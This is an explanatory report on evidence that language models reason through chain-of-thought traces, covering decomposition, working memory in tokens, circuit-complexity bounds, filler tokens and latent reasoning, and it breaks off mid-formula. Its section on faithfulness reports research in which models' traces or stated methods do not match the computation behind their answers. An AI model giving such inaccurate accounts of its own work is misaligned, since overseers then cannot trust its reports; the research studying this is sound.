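# Evidence that language models reason functionally: decomposition, working memory in tokens, and search for solutions

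## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many such models answer hard questions better when they first write intermediate text, such as a calculation, a plan or a series of failed attempts. Researchers call this text a scratchpad, a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Even *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), which objects to the word "reasoning", calls the improvement "beyond dispute". The disagreement is about why it happens. On one account, the model reasons by using the text to split a problem into parts, keep intermediate results for later steps, and try possible solutions until one works. This is the functional claim, named for what the text does in producing the answer. *Complex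 Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) states the memory part in its usual form, describing the trace as a working memory in which a model generates, stores and reuses intermediate computations.

A model asked to compute 17 × 24 may rewrite it as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, which is decomposition. It may write down 340 and 68 and add them later, which is memory. Or it may abandon that approach and try another, which is search. For example, 17 and 24 are both 3.5 away from 20.5, so it could use the difference of two squares, (20.5 − 3.5)(20.5 + 3.5) = 420.25 − 12.25 = 408. Few people would pick this method for this problem.

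### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, or small groups of digits. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The models discussed here are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads pick out which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and a feedforward network then does the heavy arithmetic, as Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains. After the last layer, the network outputs a prediction, from which the system picks one new token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed during it are the model's activations.

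The system then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the user's question, S_k is the text after k rounds, M is one run of the network including the choice of a token, and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else passes from one round to the next. Working systems do store old activations to save time, but the store contains only what the network could recompute from the tokens.

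A language model has the same number of layers whether the question is 2 + 2 or 17 × 24, so it cannot spend more computation on the harder problem in a single forward pass. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gives this as part of the reason models had trouble with long addition. The answer to 17 × 24 is 408, and it starts with 4 rather than 3 only because the 40 in 340 (17 × 20) and the 60 in 68 (17 × 4) make another hundred. A network that must answer at once has to get that carry right before it writes the first digit. If it writes 340 and 68 first, earlier passes do the multiplications and the last ones only have to add. Complexity theorists have since proved, for idealised transformers, that feeding the network's output back in as input enlarges the class of problems it can solve.

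A model can still do quite a lot in a single pass. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models to add uranium's atomic number (92) to the age at which Euler died (76) without writing a trace, so they had to recall both facts and add them in one pass. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got it right 128 times out of 128. Current models very probably also produce 408 for 17 × 24 without a trace, so that example illustrates the claim but is a weak test of it.

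### Where the long traces came from

Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write out the steps of schoolbook addition, including each carry, in what they called a scratchpad before giving the sum. Weeks later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They put eight worked solutions into the prompt, and the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with no steps. Scratchpads did not always help either. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 Python problems, it predicted the programs' outputs correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without.

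In these experiments, people supplied the steps for the model to imitate. OpenAI took a different approach with o1, released in September 2024. It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and is adjusted to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts of 2022. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the gain to o1 learning to break down tricky steps and to try a different approach when one fails, which is almost exactly the functional claim. But OpenAI showed users only a summary of each trace, so outsiders could do little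 to check this explanation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published both a recipe and full traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training of its first version, R1-Zero, rewarded only two things: a correct final answer, and a trace placed between the required tags. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

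A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408 and all 16 keep to the format. Each correct attempt then gets an A_i of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. A correct attempt gets +1.7 whether it adds 340 + 68, uses the difference of squares, or makes two slips that happen to cancel. A signal that depends on whether the final answer is right, and not on the content of the trace, is called an outcome reward.

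R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, while its traces grew steadily longer. Models trained in this way to write a long trace before answering are now called reasoning models. The growing length is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that spreading one final reward evenly over all the tokens favours longer outputs regardless of their content. They also stress that such training does not guarantee that the steps are correct. However, nobody graded R1-Zero's traces for looking like reasoning, although for the released R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. If splitting problems into parts and backtracking became more common in R1-Zero's traces during training, the most likely explanation is that traces with these steps more often ended in right answers,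 whether or not the steps caused those answers.

### Useful, valid, faithful

In this report, a trace is *useful* if its tokens help produce the answer, *valid* if its steps, read as written, correctly derive the answer, and *faithful* if it truthfully reports the computation that produced the answer. Arguments about traces often go wrong by treating these three properties as one. Levy and colleagues assess them separately. They say that the tokens are an important part of the process and can sometimes be read as steps that lead logically to the answer, but are not a faithful explanation of how the model got there.

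Suppose a model has already worked out 17 × 24 = 408 in one forward pass and then writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, together 408". The written steps are correct, but deleting them would not change the answer, so the trace is valid but not useful. It is also unfaithful if the network got 408 some other way. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of trace rationalisation, as opposed to computation.

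A trace can also be useful without being valid. Levy and colleagues imagine a procedure that writes each intermediate number ten too high and subtracts the ten whenever it reads one. Applied to 17 × 24, it would write 350 and 78 and answer 408. The written sum is wrong, since 350 + 78 is 428, but each pass can recover the correct value. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects milder cases from real traces, in which a model writes a wrong intermediate value and then continues with the right one, as if "17 × 4 = 58" were followed by "340 + 68 = 408". The rest of such a trace may well be useful, but the trace is not valid.

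If a model has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 and writes "known result: 408", its report is faithful, but the text derives nothing and doesn't help the model reach the answer. A report can also be faithful when the calculation is wrong, as when a model computes 17 × 4 as 58, writes 58 and answers 398.

A trace can be useful and valid without being faithful. For example, an answer might depend on 340 and 68 appearing in the trace, which also says that a one was carried from the tens, although the network added the two numbers by another method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it. The best-known mismatch comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 in *On the Biology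 of a Large Language Model*. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for rough sums, but described carrying when asked for its method. This was an explanation given on request rather than a trace that led to the answer, a difference that Barez and colleagues pass over when they list it among the failures of chain of thought.

Researchers do not use "faithful" consistently. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies it to a process that is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer, which in the terms above means valid and useful. By that definition, the accurate record of the bad calculation is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues include logical soundness among four conditions they call jointly necessary, although they concede a few lines earlier that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. *Faithfulness as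 Information Flow* (2026) requires that the trace determines the answer, that it captures everything in the question that bears on the answer, and that changing it changes the answer. The paper shows that none of these properties implies another. A report that traces are "unfaithful" can therefore mean several things, and in some of these senses an unfaithful trace can still be useful.

In practice, usefulness and faithfulness tend to go together. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that reasoning traces are more often faithful when the model needs them to perform well. It also cites traces that continue long after the model has settled on its answer.

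### What the functional claim needs

The functional claim holds only if the trace is useful and its tokens help in a way recognisable as decomposition, memory or search. The trace need not be valid or faithful, though validity makes the process easier to recognise. Whether the model is conscious is a separate question.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason (2025)* objects that standard definitions of reasoning, such as "thinking in a logical and systematic manner", do not fit what transformers compute. That may be right, and readers who want "reasoning" to mean more will find the functional claim too weak. But experiments could show the functional claim to be false, and it is harder to see how they could do so for the claim that models reason in the fuller sense.

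Kambhampati and colleagues mainly question the validity of reasoning traces, and they expressly exempt research into how the tokens help the model. But they also sketch a more troublesome explanation of that help. For a given task, some additional text, meaningful or not, may make a correct answer more probable, and training may simply find it. If so, a trace would improve the model's answers without doing any reasoning, and the functional claim would be false.

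According to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026), a gain from writing steps might come from the content of the text, from a chain of states in the activations that the text only partly expresses, or from the extra computation alone. Wang takes the second as the best default, but allows that the written steps can do the reasoning in tasks that require it to be written out. Even if that default is wrong, Wang's criticism of method is sound, because comparing a model with a trace to the same model without one changes the text, the activations and the amount of computation all at once.

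### Four tests

Four predictions separate the functional claim from its rivals. The list is this reference's own arrangement, though the experiments behind it are not.

1. Remove the tokens, and accuracy falls.
2. Change a token, and later steps change in the way the process predicts.
3. The steps stand in the order the process requires.
4. The process still works on problems harder than those in training.

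The simplest experiment is to remove the reasoning trace. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, prompts and output constraints stopped 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, from writing any reasoning before their answers on 43 benchmarks. A drop in accuracy shows that the trace was useful, but not that its content mattered. In 2022, Wei and colleagues controlled for this by having models replace the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. Scores stayed near those for answering directly, so extra tokens alone did not explain the gain in those models. But *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that a newer model, Opus 4.5, barred from writing a trace, rose from 45% to 51% on a set of competition problems when meaningless filler was added before the answer. A removal experiment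 on a current model therefore needs a filler condition for comparison.

Changing a token is more informative. If 68 is changed to 78 in a half-finished trace and the model continues from there, the answer should be 418 if the trace serves as memory. An answer of 391 would show only that the edit had disrupted something. A predicted change is therefore better evidence than just any change, though *Faithfulness as Information Flow* requires only the latter to call a trace necessary. Both versions of the trace are also the same length, which partly answers Wang's objection about computation. If the answer is still 408, the model may never have used the written figure, or it may have used it, recomputed it and corrected the error. These two explanations are hard to tell apart on a problem this easy.

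A token can draw only on tokens before it, so 340 and 68 must both come before 408 if the model adds them to get it, though either may come first. When Wei and colleagues moved the steps in their worked examples to after the answer, the gain disappeared, which counts against the idea that the steps merely call up relevant knowledge. Correct order in a finished trace is much weaker evidence, because solutions written by people have it too and a model can copy the layout. Incorrect order is more informative, because a model that writes 408 before the multiplication did not get that first 408 from the written steps.

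Testing a model on problems harder than those it was trained on helps show whether it has learned a procedure or only remembered cases. Nye and colleagues trained models on additions of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with model size. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a real procedure can still make errors. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. A gradual decline with length is therefore compatible with a real but fallible procedure, but a collapse on easy problems of an unfamiliar kind is not. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a transformer that had learned to write out search steps for complicated mazes. It failed when given an open field with no walls, and it often wrote extremely long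 traces.

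## Why writing steps lets a model compute more

A forward pass performs billions of operations, but most of them happen in parallel. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, so a result computed at one position can't be used at another until the next layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so any sequence of steps that each depend on the previous one has to fit within those layers before the model produces a token. A longer question gives the network more positions to work with, but the number of layers stays the same.

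### Constant depth

Complexity theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results as of August 2026. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some bits into one bit. AND, OR and NOT gates work as in logic, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly the number of gates that must run one after another.

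TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. As the input length n grows, the number of gates may grow too, perhaps to n² or n³, but the depth stays fixed. If each number inside a transformer has on the order of log n bits, about enough to record a position in the text, a constant-depth circuit can imitate one layer, using majority gates for the averaging that attention does. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a circuit that imitates all of them still has constant depth. Any problem this transformer can solve in one pass, without writing steps, is therefore in TC0.

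TC0 contains the addition and multiplication of whole numbers of any length, so 17 × 24 doesn't test its limits. Nye and colleagues' models failed at long addition without a scratchpad because of their size and training, not because of a barrier for transformers in general. The problems that probably lie outside TC0 are those with a long chain of dependent steps that nobody knows how to shorten enough. This isn't certain because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

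### Five objects and a long series of swaps

Five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, swapping 3 and 4 gives BEDCA, and swapping 1 and 5 gives AEDCB. Is there a way to find the final order after thousands of swaps without going through them one at a time?

A network could track the cups without processing the swaps one at a time. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, which the network can work out without knowing how the cups were arranged beforehand. It could combine the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the results. This way, 64 swaps take 6 rounds and 1,024 swaps take 10. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and a network of constant depth can't add rounds.

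Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, use a problem of this kind and cite Barrington's 1986 proof that tracking the order of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. This class includes working out whether an arbitrary logical formula is true. If constant-depth circuits could track five objects, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt this, though nobody has ruled it out. With four objects or fewer, the possible rearrangements have more structure and constant depth is enough.

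The problem becomes easy if the model writes the current order after each swap, because each new order depends only on the last order and the next swap. There are 120 orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case, and later swaps need no more layers than earlier ones.

Finding the next swap is tricky because the network has to count the orders it has already written and fetch the swap with the matching number. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can do this. A head that spreads its attention evenly over i tokens produces fractions with i in the denominator, so the same count gives different values at different positions in the text. The paper's "layer-norm hash" turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into the vector (x, y, −x, −y), scaled to length 1. For positive y, the vector's direction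 depends only on the ratio x/y, so the common denominator cancels. Two of these vectors have an inner product of 1 exactly when their ratios are equal, which lets an attention head pick out the right swap.

Xu and Sato trained transformers on series of 64 such rearrangements. With 8 or 16 written steps, the models got 0.8% right, about the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible orders of five objects. With 32 steps, they got 100% right. In this experiment, a model could process two rearrangements per written step, but not four.

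### How many steps buy how much

Merrill and Sabharwal's general result concerns CoT(t(n)), the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before its answer to a question of length n. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

and that CoT(t(n)) also lies within time t(n)² + n², up to logarithmic factors. TIME and SPACE stand for what a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can do with that many steps or that much memory. So t(n) written tokens are worth at least t(n) steps of a Turing machine, and at most roughly the square of that once the trace is longer than the question.

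The model gains little if the number of tokens grows only like log n. Merrill and Sabharwal placed such transformers within L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and could not name a problem that so few steps would help solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta now list them within TC0. Counting the possible traces helps explain why. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow 1,024 traces, and in general log₂ n such tokens allow only n. A wide circuit can check all of these in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and read off its answer, so the steps don't have to be done in sequence.

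For an input of length n, transformers that write about n tokens can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while reading the input once. Such a machine can track the five cups, using one state for each of their 120 possible orders. If TC0 and NC1 differ, transformers without written steps cannot recognise all regular languages. With on the order of n² tokens, a transformer can also decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, by following streets and backing out of dead ends.

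If the number of tokens may grow like any fixed power of the input length n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. For any problem in P, some Turing machine finds the answer in polynomially many steps, and the transformer can simulate it by writing one token per step. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the way its heads moved. To read a tape, the network adds up the head's moves to find its position, then finds the latest token that wrote something there. Transformers can't solve any problem outside P this way, because an ordinary computer can run each forward pass, and therefore polynomially many of them, in polynomial time.

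However, a polynomial number of steps may be too many to run. For a question of 1,000 tokens, n² steps is a million, and Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer "likely intractable in practice".

These constructions use an idealised transformer whose numbers have on the order of log(n + t(n)) bits. Each attention head divides its attention equally among only the highest-scoring positions, whereas in working models every position gets some weight. In the Turing machine construction, a position may attend to earlier positions but not to itself. The network must also be able to select part of its activations before the usual rescaling, which Merrill and Sabharwal call projected pre-norm. The upper bounds on what a transformer can do hold with or without the special attention and pre-norm. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that transformers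 with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the trace may be as long as needed. The results therefore probably don't depend on the idealised attention.

The reliance on unproved conjectures is more of a weakness, but the gain from writing steps can be proved without them for a cruder kind of transformer, whose numbers have a fixed number of bits however long the question is. In a single pass, such a transformer stays within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, and AC0 circuits provably cannot determine whether most of their input bits are 1. With a trace, it can evaluate a circuit one gate at a time, in a number of tokens proportional to the number of gates, according to a 2024 theorem of Li and colleagues that Xu and Sato restate.

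The upper bounds also imply minimum trace lengths. The one-way-street problem needs more than logarithmically many tokens, unless two complexity classes that most theorists think are different are equal. A trace of linear length is not enough for every context-free language (roughly, patterns with nested brackets) unless these can be parsed in about n² time, which no known algorithm achieves. If every algorithm for a problem takes on the order of n⁴ steps, its trace needs on the order of n² tokens, up to logarithmic factors. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite Bavandpour and colleagues (2025), who systematically worked out such minimum lengths for several natural algorithmic problems in transformers with hard attention. A model whose traces stay below the minimum as the problems grow must eventually get some of them wrong, even if its steps look convincing.

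### Dots in place of steps

Suppose the model writes a dot after each swap instead of the order of the cups. Each dot adds a position where the network can compute, and later positions can read the activations there. But the dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so it adds parallel computation without carrying a result from the last layer back to the first. When the model writes an order such as BECDA, that result does go back in at the first layer. The next pass can build on it, which lets the model do more steps in sequence.

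Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens stays within TC0. If five-cup tracking lies outside TC0, no polynomial number of filler tokens will let the transformer solve it. But they suspected that filler tokens could help with problems inside TC0 that need a lot of parallel work, and they built two such problems to test this.

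In the first, called 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, modulo 10. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. The number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length, while a layer of attention compares positions only in pairs. With dots, each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check all the sums at once for a matching third string.

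Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer (4 layers, 34 million parameters) on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it answered 100% correctly with dots. Without dots it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after training five times as long. In the second problem, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the digits were scrambled and the key came only at the end of the input. The filler was the input repeated. The best runs reached 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

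The models did not easily learn to use the dots. Half of their training examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots, which showed the models a method that works in parallel. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. When the written examples used a more natural method, in which each step depended on the result of the previous one, dots did not help in eight of nine runs. Most ordinary reasoning text has this step-by-step dependence, and Pfau and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Earlier tests had found no benefit for Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

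London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, showed how pause tokens, also called filler tokens, let a transformer simulate a circuit. Each pause token represents a gate or a wire, and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. With constant precision, polynomially many pause tokens let a transformer solve every problem in AC0, which it provably cannot do without them. With logarithmic precision, they let it solve every problem in TC0, but London and Kanade could not prove that it needs them to do so. They also proved that pause tokens cannot always replace layers. For any fixed number of layers, there are problems that a transformer cannot solve with any polynomial number of pause tokens but can solve with some larger fixed number of layers.

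One test of this used parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The accuracy of a two-layer transformer without pause tokens fell to chance by 100 bits, while one with pause tokens did far better. But the model with pause tokens also needed hints during training, which gave it the correct intermediate value for each pause token. Without hints, none of the models ever beat chance.

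This evidence suggested that a general-purpose model would not benefit from dots that nobody had trained it to use, so the six-point gain that Redwood Research later found for Opus 4.5 on competition problems is surprising. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a larger gain from the same line of work by Greenblatt, in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. These questions require serial steps, but three steps fit easily into dozens of layers, so the result does not conflict with the theory.

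Brauer and colleagues then tested two models with public weights, so that they could examine the models' internals. One task was to solve a small system of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question gave no gain on any of their tasks. This is expected if the models use the extra positions to process the question, because the computation at each position can't use text that comes later.

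They also decoded which numbers the activations at each position encoded. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. When the model wrote filler dots instead, the values appeared across the dot positions, but earlier values still appeared in earlier layers and later values in later layers, as they did when the model answered immediately. This is what we would expect if the dots allowed more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Copying the stored activations at the dots from one problem into another made the first problem's answer much more likely, though the model gave that answer in only about 6% of cases.

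Other results are mixed. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on three artificial tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but these depended heavily on the model, the task and the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds helped with counting variables in a piece of code and none helped with multi-step arithmetic. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when they prevented the filler positions from attending to the question. Those positions were therefore not working on the problem, so Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute the gains to extra computation alone. *Think Fast* (2026), which covers Redwood Research's no-trace benchmarks, found practically no effect of filler in the pooled results, though repeating the question helped some models moderately.

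The six points that Opus 4.5 gained are probably real, but they do not carry over to tasks in general. When the work can be done in parallel, filler can account for part of a trace's benefit. A long serial problem such as the five cups is a better test of whether written steps matter, because in theory dots cannot match written steps on such a problem.

### Feeding back activations instead of words

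The extra depth comes from feeding results back into the network, and those results don't have to be words. In latent reasoning, the network's activations are fed back in without choosing a token. One design uses the final activations as the next input. Another, the looped transformer, runs the activations for the whole text through the same layers again.

Xu and Sato compare written and latent reasoning by drawing a calculation as a graph, with one node for each operation. For 17 × 24, the nodes are 17 × 20, 17 × 4 and the final sum. A written trace works through these three nodes one at a time, so its length grows with the number of nodes. Latent reasoning can handle all the nodes at the same depth together, so it needs two rounds, one for both products and one for the sum. But it needs a larger network, since in Xu and Sato's construction the number of parameters grows with the size of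 the graph.

They prove that about log n rounds of latent reasoning let a transformer compute everything that logarithmic-depth circuits with majority gates can, while log n written tokens leave it in TC0. With this many steps, latent reasoning is therefore strictly more powerful if the two circuit classes differ. Their experiments with looped transformers fit this. On the 64 rearrangements, accuracy was 0.8% with 4 loops and 100% with 6, which is also the number of rounds it takes to combine 64 items in pairs. The table gives their accuracies on all four tasks.

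| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Connections in a graph | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance between strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

A loop takes more computation than a written step because each loop reprocesses the whole text. But Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time on modern hardware.

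Written traces also have the advantage of randomness. A model usually samples each token from the probabilities the network assigns, so a trace can carry out a randomised algorithm, such as estimating how many solutions a logical formula has by trying many random assignments. Latent reasoning as Xu and Sato define it is deterministic until it produces an output token. They prove that it cannot match written traces on some approximate counting problems, provided that randomised methods are more powerful than deterministic ones on those problems. This advantage doesn't seem to depend on language, since a latent reasoner with a supply of random numbers should have it too.

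### What trained models can take from this

If no transformer of a given kind can solve a problem in one pass, then training cannot produce one that does. But a proof that some transformer could track the cups by writing their order doesn't show that training would produce it, because the weights in the proof are chosen by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their constructions do not directly imply that models can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. In the work on dots, Pfau and colleagues' models could have used a method that works, but they mostly failed to learn it without tailored examples. Baherwani and colleagues tried both reinforcement learning and training on examples with Qwen3-235B, and neither produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

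These limits apply to problems that grow without end while the network stays the same, so they are looser in practice than they sound. Combining 64 swaps in pairs takes six rounds, and a model with 94 layers has room for many more, so in principle it might track all 64 without writing anything. If it fails, the more likely reason is that training never led it to the method. Writing out the steps may then help because tracking one swap at a time is easier to learn.

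The proofs also don't require a trace that anyone can read. The transformer that tracks the cups would work just as well if it wrote an arbitrary code for each of the 120 orders. The theory shows that a trace can carry a serial computation too long for the layers alone, but experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model's trace does so.

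## Decomposition: splitting a problem into parts

Memorising the product of every pair of two-digit numbers means learning 8,100 products, and for three-digit numbers it means learning 810,000. Schoolbook multiplication needs only the 100 products of single digits and a rule for adding with carries, and works for numbers of any length. Splitting 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 therefore reduces what a learner has to know. This benefit is separate from the serial depth that written steps add, so even a network with plenty of layers could gain from it.

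### Why small steps are easier to learn

Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, generalize the argument by counting the entries in an imaginary lookup table. If a question depends on *N* quantities with *K* possible values each, a table that gives the answer at once needs *K*^*N* entries. A table for a step that uses only *a* of those quantities needs *K*^*a* entries. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a question involves about four quantities on average and a single step about two. With 100 possible values for each quantity, the whole question needs 100 million entries and each kind of step needs 10,000.

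A standard theorem connects the size of the table to the amount of training data. Take a predictor that L bits are enough to describe, and train it on s examples. With probability 1 − δ, its error on new cases exceeds its error on the examples by at most

√((L + ln(2/δ)) / 2s)

A description 100 times shorter thus gives roughly the same guarantee from 100 times fewer examples.

Kang and colleagues checked whether transformers behave like lookup tables. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K problems, and it did substantially better with 1,000 worked solutions than with 7,000 bare answers. The comparison is not quite fair because, as they concede, a worked solution contains more information than a bare answer. But it suggests that the model did not discover how to split the problems when it saw only the answers.

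### A path through a tree

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats answering as a choice among N possible answers and a reasoning trace as a path through a tree. If the tree has n levels, with m branches at each branching point, it has mⁿ = N endpoints. Writing steps replaces one choice among N answers with n choices among m branches. For 64 answers, that could be two choices among 8 branches or six choices between 2.

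They estimate the error of a single choice as

E ≈ c · m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

where m is the number of options, D the number of training examples, c a constant, and d the number of dimensions along which the inputs really vary. More options raise the error in two ways. The same examples have to cover more options, so the nearest relevant example is further away, which gives a factor of (m/D)^(1/d). The options also crowd closer together, so the network's output has to change faster between them, which gives another factor of m^(1/d).

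The errors of successive choices add up, at worst. Leaving out the common factor c · D^(−1/d), the comparison is between

- answering at once: m₁^(2/d) × m₂^(2/d) × … × mₙ^(2/d)
- answering in steps: m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d)

Splitting a problem into steps reduces the error when the product of the steps' errors is larger than their sum. If d is 2, the exponent is 1, and splitting 64 answers into two choices among 8 reduces the error from 64 to 16. Splitting 4 answers into two choices between 2 doesn't reduce it, because 2 × 2 = 2 + 2. If d is 6, splitting the 64 answers doesn't reduce the error either, because each choice among 8 then has an error of 8^(1/3) = 2. For a given number of steps, the error is lowest when every step has the same number of options, and the best number of options per step is m* = e^(d/2).

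The same formula covers traces that are longer than the problem requires. Nadgir and colleagues represent these as deeper trees in which several paths lead to the same answer. A trace r times as long has in effect m^(1/r) options per step, and its error is proportional to r · n · m^(2/(rd)). Each step gets easier, but there are more steps to get wrong. For 64 answers and d = 2, the formula gives:

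| Steps | Effective options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 20.7 |

The best length is (2/d) · ln N, or about four steps here. If a tree already has fewer than m* branches per level, adding more steps makes it worse.

In small transformers trained on artificial true-or-false puzzles, Nadgir and colleagues found, as they expected, that error was lowest when the tree branched equally at every level. Longer traces hurt on trees with few branches but helped on trees with many. They then gave Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 mathematical problems with five different instructions, ranging from showing only the important steps to checking every step, in some cases twice. Error was mostly lowest at intermediate lengths, though the hardest competition problems showed no clear optimum. This supports the formula only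 weakly, because the instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how much, and Nadgir and colleagues chose how to group the competition problems to get the clearest signal. They say these results do not definitively prove that an optimal length exists.

The derivation also has a gap, since it gives only an upper limit on the error of answering at once, which the comparison then treats as the error itself. The predictions depend heavily on d, which is hard to measure for a real task. In an image-classification experiment, Nadgir and colleagues' fit gave a d of about 6.5, while an earlier estimate was 15 ± 5. The best number of options per step is about 25 if d is 6.5 and about 1,800 if d is 15, so with the higher value it would be better not to split a choice among 1,000 answers. The model gives a reason why splitting can help and why traces can be too long, but it can't yet be used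 to work out how long a trace should be. It also leaves out backtracking, since it counts every wrong choice as an error in the answer.

### Facts that never appear together

The formula assumes the model has seen enough examples of the whole question, but often it has seen none. Encyclopedia pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of its capital. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to argue that steps help because training text is local, meaning it mostly mentions closely related things together.

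Suppose A influences C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

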